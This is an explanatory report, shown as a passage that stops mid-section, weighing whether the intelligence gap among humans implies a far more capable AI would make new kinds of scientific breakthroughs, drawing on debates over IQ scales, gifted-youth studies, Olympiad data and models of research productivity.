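# Does the intelligence gap between humans show that a far more capable AI would make new kinds of scientific breakthrough?

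## The argument and the terms it uses

Most scientists never transform their field, but a few exceptional ones have, with Albert Einstein the usual example. According to the argument from the intelligence gap, if a difference in intelligence explains this contrast, then an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than Einstein would make discoveries of a kind that people have not made.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design still better ones, and called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for it. Good's example was engineering. The argument from the intelligence gap applies similar reasoning to physics, biology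 and the other sciences, and it needs premises about discovery that Good's does not.

The everyday meaning of "intelligence" is too broad for anyone to test a claim about it, so this report uses narrower terms. *Ability* means what tests of reasoning measure in people. Psychologists find that people who do well on one such test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as recalling strings of digits. They summarise the shared part of the scores in a statistic called *g*, or general intelligence. *Output* means what a scientist produces, which researchers measure by papers, citations, patents, prizes or discoveries. The report separates ability from output because the argument infers one from the other. The *human range* is the span from the least to the most able people on a given task or measure.

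### The steps

1. People differ greatly in ability.
2. That difference explains why a few people make breakthroughs and most do not.
3. The relation between ability and breakthroughs continues above the human range.
4. An AI can stand far up the same scale.
5. Breakthroughs remain that thinking can reach.

Therefore such an AI would make them.

Any of the five steps can be false even if the others are true. Step 2 is a causal claim, and a correlation between test scores and careers would not establish it, since Einstein also differed from his contemporaries in education, timing and choice of problem. Step 3 extrapolates to levels of intelligence that no person has reached. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's doubt that this works, since problems may grow in complexity so fast that machines run into the same limits as people. Step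 4 assumes that one scale can measure both a person and a program. Step 5 is more about the world than about minds. If the next advance in some field depends on a measurement that nobody has taken, a better thinker may have to wait for it too.

The steps of the argument do not establish how many breakthroughs would follow or how quickly. People who use the argument often give numbers anyway, and these depend heavily on how large they think the intelligence gap between humans is.

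### Small gap or large gap

The best-known picture comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He draws intelligence as a long line with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, all near the left end. He contrasts this with the line he thinks most people have in mind, which has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He places the two men close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he argues that their brains differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's. The small-gap version of the argument holds that all humans sit close together on the full scale of possible minds, so a modest step past Einstein leads to something very different.

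Yudkowsky fills the empty stretch of the scale to the right of Einstein with "Jupiter Brains", planet-sized computers from science fiction, though he concedes in the same essay that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that the human brain evolved for hunting and competing for food, and needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers unaided. It would be surprising if such a brain were the best possible one for physics. That is a fair reason to think a mind could be more capable than Einstein's, but it leaves open what such a mind would discover.

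Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at the Singularity Summit in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to culture, because he himself had read about Jupiter Brains at twelve. He also reports Carl Shulman's remark that some academics seem to space the mouse, the chimpanzee, the professor and Einstein evenly along the line.

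Hofstadter's objection deserves more than that, because the spacing between minds on a line depends on what the line measures. Yudkowsky measures distance in the space of brain designs, and on that measure his picture is hard to fault. But if the line measures how much theoretical physics each could produce, the village idiot and the chimpanzee are both near zero, and Einstein is far from either. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky can both be right about the spacing, since they may be measuring different things. For an argument about scientific discovery, Hofstadter's measure looks at least as relevant as Yudkowsky's.

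The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the small-gap version to a much wider audience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that a dumb person and a clever person, on a less parochial view, have "nearly indistinguishable minds". Brundage, in a review of the book, notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in holding that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than that between Einstein and a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas (p. 70).

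Bostrom gave the fullest reasoning in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 lexical tokens, with the physicist Edward Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so he concluded that the changes that made the human mind must have been relatively minor. Yet they took the lineage from broken branches to intercontinental missiles, so further small changes to whatever does the thinking could have enormous consequences. This is the strongest inference on the small-gap side because it rests on something that happened. But it is a single case, and both the missiles and Witten's work on string theory also depended on thousands of years of people writing down and passing on what they had learned.

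The large-gap version of the argument also uses Einstein but starts from the opposite premise, that exceptional people far surpass ordinary ones. It concludes that a system that far surpassed exceptional people would surpass their discoveries too. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one such standard for superintelligence, which is that it exceed John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario in which AIs reach "IQ 340" and are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond a village idiot.

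Aaronson's definition doesn't work if the small-gap premise is true. If von Neumann and an average person are nearly indistinguishable, then a machine that is to von Neumann as he was to the average person is nearly indistinguishable from von Neumann. The large-gap version of the argument requires a wide gap between humans because it uses that gap as its unit of measurement, whereas the small-gap version requires the gap to be narrow enough that an improving AI crosses it almost unnoticed.

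The difference shows in forecasts of how long AI would take to rise through the human range to the level of a genius. In Bostrom's talk, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's, but it passes Witten "a few moments later". In the gradual scenario of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, machines reach the average human level in 2070 and Einstein's fifty years later, in 2120.

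Someone can consistently accept both pictures by using two scales, with people close together in brain design and far apart in output. The argument then depends on two things that neither picture shows: how steeply output rises with small changes in design, and whether it keeps rising steeply past the best human.

The more recent *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, largely avoids the question of spacing by starting from human genius and multiplying its speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Improvements in the quality of thought would add to that advantage.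 The supplement also says that small advantages in science and technology have often let one group of people dominate another, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example.

Step 4, however, is about the quality of a mind rather than its speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, separates speed, quality, and the number of minds working together. Running a mind ten times faster has a clear meaning, but it is not obvious how anyone would multiply its quality by ten. In another example, Aaronson imagines an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster. He chose speed because he wanted to assume nothing that might be impossible, and if a computer can simulate a brain at all, a faster computer can simulate it faster. This Einstein is no more able than the original.

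### IQ is a rank

Phrases such as "IQ 340" make step 4 look easier than it is. *It's not even clear what it would mean* explains that the first IQ scores were ratios, so a six-year-old with the test results of an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Later tests instead state how far a person is from the population average, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A modern IQ is therefore a way of expressing a person's rank in the population. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 1 person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 31,600 scores above 160, which is four.

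Testers spaced IQ scores so that the results would form a bell curve. A score of 160 therefore does not mean that a person has 60 percent more of anything than someone who scores 100, and the step from 130 to 160 is not the same amount of reasoning as the step from 100 to 130.

The number of people also limits how high a rank-based IQ can go. Among some eight billion people, the formula puts the highest scorer at about 195. An IQ of 200 would belong to 1 person in 76 billion, and an IQ of 1,000 would lie sixty standard deviations above the mean, far beyond any rank in the actual population. The older ratio does not give an IQ of 1,000 a clear meaning either. A six-year-old with that score would need the results of an average sixty-year-old, but average scores stop rising in early adulthood, so the score would not identify a particular level of ability. "IQ 1,000" therefore has no defined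 meaning beyond "very high".

Bostrom imagined an AI that took IQ tests and scored 6,455. According to a reader's summary of his sixth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), such a machine might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer standard test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his exchange with Aaronson, noted that this had in a sense already happened. Since the 1970s, a few lines of code have been enough to outdo anyone at recalling digits, and old-fashioned programs could also beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary questions and at completing geometric patterns. None of these programs cured a disease. Pinker defends IQ as a measure of differences among people, but he denies that anyone can usefully extend it beyond the range in which psychologists developed it.

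His examples show that general competence cannot be inferred from a score. They do not rule out a broader scale, and Aaronson replied that people would recognise a mind of greater insight if they met one, whether or not they had a number for it. Comparing AI systems with people is still difficult in practice. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that AI systems have strengths and weaknesses unlike those of people, so a system can be far above Einstein on one task and below a child on another. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* adds that testers have so far compared AI results with human ones, and that people may not know how much smarter a system is once it has passed them.

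### Breakthroughs, and three senses of "new"

In this report, a *breakthrough* is a discovery that rests on a concept or principle absent from the theory it replaces. General relativity qualifies because it explains gravity by the curvature of space and time, an idea absent from Newton's theory. The prediction of Neptune in 1846 doesn't qualify, because astronomers used Newton's laws to calculate the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Solving a hard problem isn't necessarily a breakthrough, since a problem can go unsolved for a century and then be solved with known methods.

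"New" is just as slippery, and the argument's conclusion changes with the sense in which one takes it.

A discovery may be new only in that it comes *earlier* than it otherwise would have. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) gives his fast Einstein the physics of 1904 and expects him to reach the same theories sooner, with special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Bostrom's talk describes something similar on a larger scale, a "telescoping of the future" in which machines quickly develop what people might eventually have developed, such as cures for ageing.

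An *unreached* discovery is one that people could understand but would in practice never have found. *Einstein-Years* (2022), a physicist's reply to Aaronson, gives an example for one person. It judges that a century of Einstein's thought would not have produced the Standard Model, the modern theory of elementary particles, because his background and interests were leading him elsewhere. A century of work by many physicists did produce it. One of Aaronson's critics, in a comment in *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), likewise accepted that a faster Einstein might have delivered his known papers within days, but doubted that anyone could say how much more he would have produced. No example can be confirmed for humanity as a whole, because even if an AI produced a theory that nobody had thought of, a sceptic could always reply that somebody would have found it in another fifty years.

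The last kind is the *incomprehensible* discovery, which people could not understand even if someone showed it to them. For example, no amount of teaching would make a chimpanzee understand general relativity. Conitzer explains that he cannot give an equivalent example for humans, because a person cannot describe an option that no person could have dreamed of. He instead uses the analogy of ants trying to align human beings with the ants' interests.

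The small-gap version, which compares humans with mice and chimpanzees, suggests that a far more capable AI might produce science that humans could not understand. The large-gap version gives this idea much less support. Ordinary physicists did not find general relativity, but they could follow it once Einstein had published it, and students now learn it in a university course. If a machine were as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond other physicists, we would naturally expect it to produce theories that people could not have found but could still learn.

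The question matters for catastrophic risk because safety planning usually begins by listing the weapons a system might help to build and the networks it might break into, with a safeguard against each. Nobody can complete that list in advance if a system can find science that people lack. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's book, compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* discusses, objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. A theory does have to become a device or an organism before it can hurt anyone. But the worry does not depend on physics that people could not understand, because a weapon that human scientists would have invented in 2080 is also missing from today's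 list.

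## How well ability scores predict scientific achievement

Step 2 of the argument is that differences in ability explain why only a few people make breakthroughs. If that is right, higher scores should go with greater scientific achievement, even among people who score far above average.

The threshold hypothesis is popular but apparently false, according to the psychologist Stewart-Williams in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. The idea is that ability helps people achieve more only up to some level, usually an IQ of 120. About one person in eleven scores above 120, so if the hypothesis were true, some 700 million people would have all the ability that science can use, and something else would have to explain what set Einstein apart from them.

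Some evidence does seem to support a threshold. Researchers who study only experts have reported no relation between cognitive ability and skill. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* discusses the critics' answer, that a sample of experts leaves out most of the population and so contains little variation in ability. Similarly, height is useful in basketball, but its correlation with performance among professionals is trivial and sometimes even negative, because almost all of them are tall.

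Older studies of gifted children could not settle the matter either. Lewis Terman, who began the best-known one in the 1920s, selected children from roughly the top 1 percent, with a cut-off just below an IQ of 140. Few of them scored far above the cut-off, and nobody studied those few systematically (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). Lubinski and Benbow argue in *Intellectual Precocity* that a proper test of the threshold would need an exam hard enough to separate people within the top 1 percent, a large sample, outcomes that most gifted people do not reach, and enough years for careers to develop.

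### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Lubinski and Benbow's own project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, meets those requirements. In talent searches that started in 1972, its researchers gave children the SAT, an American college entrance test, before they turned 13. The children's scores varied widely at that age, whereas by 17 or 18, when most people take the SAT, nearly all of them would have scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. A score of 500 on the mathematics part put a child in the top 0.5% for their age, and 700 put them in the top 0.01%.

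Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, into four equal groups by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the highest quarter was more likely than the lowest to have earned a doctorate, published research or literary work, or secured a patent. About one in ten of the highest quarter had an income in the top 5 percent of the population, compared with about one in twenty of the lowest, which is the same rate as the general public. The lowest quarter still earned doctorates, published and secured patents at well above the public's rates.

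*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scorers achieve more simply because they went to better universities and stayed longer. It compared 1,586 participants only with others who had the same highest degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher mathematics scores from before age 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

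The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 percent earned a doctorate, compared with under 2 percent of the population, and 15 percent held a patent, compared with about 1 percent. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (2006), Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people in this ability range with 586 students from leading graduate programmes and found similar levels of success by their mid-30s. A test at age 12 had identified a group about as successful as one that admissions committees chose roughly ten years later using full academic records.

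These results count heavily against a threshold at 120, since everyone in the study was already well above it. But the case against a threshold is less complete than its defenders suggest. Almost all the evidence comes from one project and one circle of researchers. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), who are part of that circle, reject the threshold in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* but add that interests and lifestyle preferences matter too. Lubinski and Benbow also write that the top 1 percent contains over a third of the whole range of ability, which assumes that IQ points are equal steps, when IQ only ranks people.

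The outcomes measured are also modest compared with Einstein's work. One American in a hundred has a patent, and very few patents contain a breakthrough. Of the 320 people in the extreme group, 85 percent had no patent and only 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes 18 participants who got tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at top-50 American universities. Their average mathematics score before age 13 was 697, almost exactly the 1-in-10,000 mark, but one of them had scored 580. Most people with high scores never reach such posts, even though high scores are common among those who do.

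### What "10.5 percent of the variance" measures

Lubinski and Benbow report that mathematics and verbal scores from early adolescence accounted for 10.5 percent of the variance in creative outcomes 35 years later. This is a share of the differences in outcomes among the people studied, so it does not mean that ability explains about a tenth of scientific success.

The analysis began with 563 participants who had taken the SAT by age 13 and later took tests of spatial ability. By age 48, 160 of them had produced at least one patent or refereed publication. The researchers sorted these 160 people into four categories: publications in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences (27 people), publications in biology or medicine (35), publications in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (65), and patents without a publication (33). The 10.5 percent measures how well SAT scores predicted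 which category a person fell into, and so the *kind* of work they did. Adding spatial scores raised the figure to 18 percent. The calculation left out the other 403 participants and treated a person with one patent the same as a person with forty.

The result still matters for the argument because it shows how much a single score leaves out. Participants who later secured patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, while those who published in the humanities tended to be stronger in verbal reasoning. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) found a similar division among 2,409 participants in "tilt", a person's mathematics score minus their verbal score. Two people with the same total can be suited to quite different discoveries, which is a problem for ranking people and machines on a single scale.

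### The Mathematical Olympiad

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses data from mathematics to give better evidence on the size of achievement. Agarwal and Gaule are economists with no connection to the talent searches. They studied the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six secondary-school students. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. Agarwal and Gaule looked up the doctorates of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, and their mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. Because they started from the contestants rather than from successful mathematicians, their data include everyone who later left mathematics.

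The average score was 16 and the standard deviation was 11. The table below gives Agarwal and Gaule's estimates for one extra point, adjusted for the year and the contestant's country, and what those estimates imply for 11 extra points.

| Outcome | Average among contestants | One extra point | 11 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +11 percentage points |
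| Mathematical publications | – | +2.6% | about +33% |
| Citations | – | +4.3% | about +60% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | +1.1 percentage points |
| Fields medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | +0.33 percentage points |

In this group, a score one standard deviation higher thus goes with about a third more publications and 60 percent more citations. Everyone in the group had already qualified for a national team, so a difference that would look tiny on an ordinary school test goes with a large difference in output. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ability stopped mattering above some threshold.

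Part of the effect arises because higher scorers were more likely to stay in mathematics. Only 22 percent of contestants took a doctorate in the subject, and those who left for medicine or finance would have published little or no mathematics however able they were. The extra third of publications therefore reflects both a greater chance of becoming a mathematician and greater output among those who did.

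The estimate for the Fields medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, is the most striking and the least secure. The average contestant's chance of winning is 0.2 percent, and a contestant one standard deviation (11 points) above the mean would have a chance 0.33 percentage points higher, more than twice the average. If the same straight line continued downwards, a contestant one standard deviation below the mean would have an impossible chance of minus 0.13 percent. The real relation must therefore curve, but only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal, too few to show the curve's shape.

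Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants with mathematicians who had never competed. The 145 gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields medal as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. The gap was much smaller for ordinary publications, and they suggest that talent may matter even more for exceptional work than for routine work. That would favour the large-gap version of the argument. But the group of medallists is so small that one Fields medal more or fewer would change their rate by 0.7 percentage points, so the figure of fifty is only a rough indication that the gap is large.

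Winning gold at the Olympiad was also far from sufficient for winning a Fields Medal. About 8 percent of contestants, or some 380 people, won gold. Even if all nine or so Fields medallists were among them, more than 95 percent of gold medallists never won a Fields Medal.

Contestants' home countries mattered about as much as their scores. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. The gaps in publications and citations are each about as large as the estimated gap between contestants whose Olympiad scores differ by 13 points, which is more than a standard deviation. On these figures, a contestant from a low-income country who scored 29 would publish about as much as one from a rich country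 who scored 16.

Agarwal and Gaule cannot explain the penalty. Universities in poor countries are often worse, and a talented person with little money has more reason to choose a career that pays quickly. Contestants from poorer countries may also train harder for the Olympiad. If so, the same score would overstate their ability relative to others, and the penalty would partly be a measurement error, although training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries.

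### Do early stars become the best adults?

A review published in *Science* in December 2025 seems to point the other way. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined data on more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, chess and sport. They concluded that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are mostly different people. In sport, 82 percent of international-level juniors never reached that level as seniors, and 72 percent of international-level seniors had not reached it as juniors. Combining the two figures, they described the groups as "nearly 90%" different. They found about the same difference between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten, and between top school pupils and top university students.

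This looks like bad news for anyone who thinks early ability explains later achievement. It is much less so once base rates come in, that is, how many people were in each group to begin with. Imagine a pool of 10,000 young people in some field, 100 of whom are early stars:

| | Reach the very top | Reach the level just below | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stars | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
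| Everyone else | 50 | 60 | 9,790 | 9,900 |

Of the 100 early stars, 20 reach the very top as adults, along with 50 people who were not early stars. The two groups, early stars and top adults, contain 150 people in total, and 87 percent of them belong to only one group. Yet an early star has a 1 in 5 chance of reaching the top, compared with about 1 in 200 for anyone else, so early stars are about forty times as likely to get there. Most top adults were still not early stars, because early stars are outnumbered 99 to 1.

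The invented numbers are close to the real ones. Güllich and colleagues report an odds ratio of 49 for athletes who reached international junior championships, the same as in the imaginary pool. (An odds ratio divides one group's odds of success by the other's, and is somewhat higher than the ratio of their chances.) They also say that the two findings are compatible.

Their measure of difference also depends on the sizes of the groups. It is the share of people across the two groups who belong to only one. They report that the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of adult earners are 99 percent different. Because the second group is five times as large, the figure would be 80 percent even if every one of those children became a top earner. It would be a little over 99 percent if test scores and earnings were unrelated. The reported figure does suggest that childhood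 scores are a weak guide to very high earnings, but salary is a poor stand-in for scientific output.

### When selection reverses a relation

Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among the very best adults, better peak performance goes with worse early performance. Base rates cannot explain this pattern. They compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and found that the laureates' work had ranked lower in citations early in their careers. In a separate comparison of 45 German laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, the laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to gain their first professorship.

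The imaginary pool shows how this can happen even when early success is a large advantage. Suppose a researcher studies only the elite, the 170 people in the first two columns. A third of the 60 early stars reached the very top, compared with 45 percent of the other 110. Within the elite, early success appears to be a handicap, although in the whole pool it multiplied a person's chances by forty.

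The reversal comes from how people enter the elite. Those who excel early get in fairly easily, perhaps because teachers, coaches and prize committees already know them. Others need a different strength, such as unusual persistence or a late change of field, and that strength may also help them achieve more once they are in. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Two things that each help people enter a group can be negatively correlated among its members.

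Several critics have raised this objection to the review. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that the negative slope among elite performers is "the mechanical consequence of selection". In a post excerpted on bubbles.town, Alex Dimakis says the review makes two mistakes, falling for Berkson's paradox and neglecting base rates, though he grants that it acknowledges the much better odds of early stars. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* examines the general problem using simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor, and that the result depends strongly on how narrowly a researcher defines the elite.

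Güllich and colleagues considered whether their result might be a statistical artefact of restriction of range (the basketball problem) or of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time. They argued that neither effect fits a relation that turns negative. That is a reasonable reply for those two effects, but it does not address Berkson's paradox, which can produce such a relation.

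Nivard may be too confident in the other direction. In the simplest statistical models, selecting an elite by adult performance alone shrinks a positive relation between early and adult performance but doesn't reverse it. A reversal requires early success to help people enter the group independently of their adult performance. Nobel Prize nominations might well work that way, because nominators know about early fame, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole difference. Güllich and colleagues could also be right that wide early experience helps. In their data, future laureates had worked in more disciplines and occupations than winners of national awards.

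The review's comparisons of scientists don't include a test of reasoning. They use citations, scholarships and the age at which a person became a professor, which measure early output and recognition. An extremely able physicist can be slow to publish. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that early success identifies the next Einstein, but it provides little evidence about whether Einstein's ability helped him.

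### What the correlations leave open about cause

Researchers measured these young people's ability years before their achievements, so the achievements cannot have caused the scores. But other things, such as family wealth, could have caused both. Agarwal and Gaule cite American research by Bell and colleagues, who found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Rich parents can pay for a mathematics tutor, who might raise a child's scores, and for a laboratory internship, which might help the child become a scientist. Agarwal and Gaule don't try to explain where Olympiad talent comes from. They use "talent" to mean whatever mixture of innate ability and practice lets a teenager solve the problems.

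A high score can also help a person's career because other people know about it. The talent searches told researchers and families which children were exceptional, and Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough special education for such children raises their chance of an outstanding career. An Olympiad medal can win someone a place at a leading university. If a high score leads to a better education, some of the later achievement is due to that education.

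The best evidence that ability itself contributes to scientific achievement comes from comparing people with the same degree. Berkson's paradox also applies to doctorates, because people who earned one despite a lower score probably had more of something else, such as determination or a good supervisor. This should have narrowed the gap, yet the high scorers were still more likely to have a patent or publication. That does not rule out the effects of richer parents or better schooling before the test, but it makes it hard to believe that scores predict achievement only because high scorers are more likely to get a degree.

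Even if higher ability fully caused the greater achievement, there would be a gap in the argument, because much of scientific success is competitive. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields medals every four years. If every contestant since 1981 had scored 11 points more at the Olympiad, the number of medals would have been the same. University posts are limited as well, and Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence from Borjas and Doran that American mathematicians fared worse when Soviet colleagues arrived after 1991. Comparing people can therefore show that the more able tend to win these competitions without showing that greater ability overall would lead to more discoveries.

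Agarwal and Gaule argue that other mathematicians could not easily replace the work lost when talented people leave the field, and they point to the medallists' outsized share of the highest achievements. But that share only shows who proved the theorems, so we cannot use it to estimate how many of them somebody else would have proved a few years later.

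## Why small differences in ability can go with large differences in output

A small share of scientists write a large share of the papers. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), reports that in a variety of disciplines 5 or 6 percent of publishing scientists produce about half of the papers. Many people with a doctorate publish one paper or none, while the mathematician Arthur Cayley published almost a thousand. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb for this pattern, the number of scientists with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*², so for every 100 scientists with one paper, about 25 have two and only one has ten. Citations are even more unequal. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes such differences as important but often oversold.

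In the Mathematical Olympiad data, modest gaps in scores go with large gaps in output, but the data don't show why. Step 3 of the argument requires an explanation, because whether output keeps rising past the best human depends on what makes it rise among humans. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to quite different expectations for a machine.

### Many factors multiplied together

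William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, collected figures on the papers and patents of researchers in industrial laboratories, national laboratories and universities. According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, he reported in 1957 that most researchers produced little and a few produced a great deal, with output roughly following a log-normal distribution (the logarithms of the figures form a bell curve).

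Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. He listed eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and persisting with the changes that a journal asks for. If a person's chances of clearing them are *p*₁ to *p*₈, the rate at which that person publishes is proportional to

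*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈.

Someone who is 50 percent better than average at each hurdle will therefore publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). Even a 10 percent advantage at each of the eight would more than double output. Shockley treated the factors as separate, but a single ability could raise several of them, and multiplying them would then magnify a small difference in that ability.

The size of the effect depends on how many factors rise. The table shows output as a multiple of the average when the other factors stay at their average levels.

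| Factors raised | Each 50% better | Each twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 64 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 256 |

Better reasoning would presumably help with finding a problem, recognising a result, deciding when to stop, and writing. It is less clear that it would help with the determination to submit a paper. A machine twice as good as an average scientist at four of the eight hurdles would produce 16 times as much, compared with 256 times as much if it were twice as good at all eight.

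One weak factor can also cancel the gains from the others. A system that is 50 percent better than average at seven hurdles and a tenth as good as average at the eighth would produce only 1.7 times the average output. If it were a hundredth as good at the eighth, it would produce about a sixth of the average. A reader of the post points out that "working on it" contains several factors, such as getting funding and setting up the experiment, and any of these can be zero. Another reader replies that collaborators can cover for each other's weaknesses. People could do the laboratory work for a machine, but its output would then depend partly on their pace.

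The hurdle model also has a ceiling, because no chance can exceed 100 percent. If an average researcher has a two-in-three chance at each of the eight hurdles, someone 50 percent better at each one clears them all every time. That person publishes 25.6 times as many papers per attempt as the average researcher, and anyone more able could publish more only by making more attempts. On this model, a machine far above the human range gains a great deal from its speed and possibly very little from the quality of its thought. However, the model counts papers rather than discoveries, and a physicist can make a discovery without clearing the last two hurdles, which concern publication in a journal.

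### Problems that defeated everyone else

Another explanation, the difficulty model, is based on the kind of problems people work on. When people carry water to a fire, someone half as strong as another carries half as much, and it still helps. Theoretical physics is different because nobody gets credit for solving a problem again, and the open problems are those that everyone else has failed to solve.

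In a simple model, every problem in a field has a difficulty, and a researcher can solve any problem up to their own level. Suppose a thousand researchers, the best of them at level 99, have solved everything up to 99. A newcomer at level 100 can then solve all the problems of difficulty 100, which are beyond everyone else. The newcomer is only about 1 percent ahead of the next best person on this scale, but makes all the new discoveries. Einstein's brain could therefore have differed very little from his colleagues' even though his output differed enormously.

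The model does not imply that a mind slightly better than Einstein's would outproduce him by as much as he outproduced ordinary physicists. Einstein's advantage was so large because many ordinary physicists had already solved the problems within their reach. A slightly better mind would have the same advantage over Einstein only if many physicists as able as him had already solved the problems within his reach, and there have never been many such physicists. Suppose that 40 problems within Einstein's reach are still open and another 5 lie just beyond it. Einstein could solve 40 and the better mind 45, which is an eighth more.

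Many copies of the better mind might finish all 45 quickly. Further progress would then require an even better mind, and how much that mind achieved would depend on how many problems lay in the next band of difficulty. We can't infer that number from the record of human discoveries, which contains only problems that humans have solved.

Difficulty is also probably not a single number. The physicist Richard Feynman was known for solving integrals that other people couldn't, and he credited a method he had learned from a book, differentiating under the integral sign, which universities rarely taught. His colleagues tried all the standard methods before they brought him an integral, so the ones he saw needed a different method, and he didn't have to be cleverer than his colleagues to solve them. A defender of the difficulty model can apply it separately to each group of researchers who know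 the same methods. That works reasonably well for people, but a machine's methods may be unlike anyone's. It might solve a problem that Einstein couldn't without being more capable than him in general. It might also be more capable than him in most respects and still lack the method that a particular problem needs.

Not all models of research give such steep returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many disparate problems, in which each tenfold increase in resources brings roughly the same additional benefit. If ten times the effort solved 20 more problems, ten thousand times the effort would solve 80 more. The law is about resources, not ability, so it does not contradict the difficulty model. But running an AI faster or running more copies of it is closer to adding resources than to increasing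 ability, and under this law even an enormous increase in speed or copies would bring a modest return.

### Credit that accumulates

The explanations so far assume that a scientist with a hundred times the output has contributed about a hundred times as much. Merton gave reasons to doubt this in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), where he described how eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for joint work and for discoveries that several people make independently.

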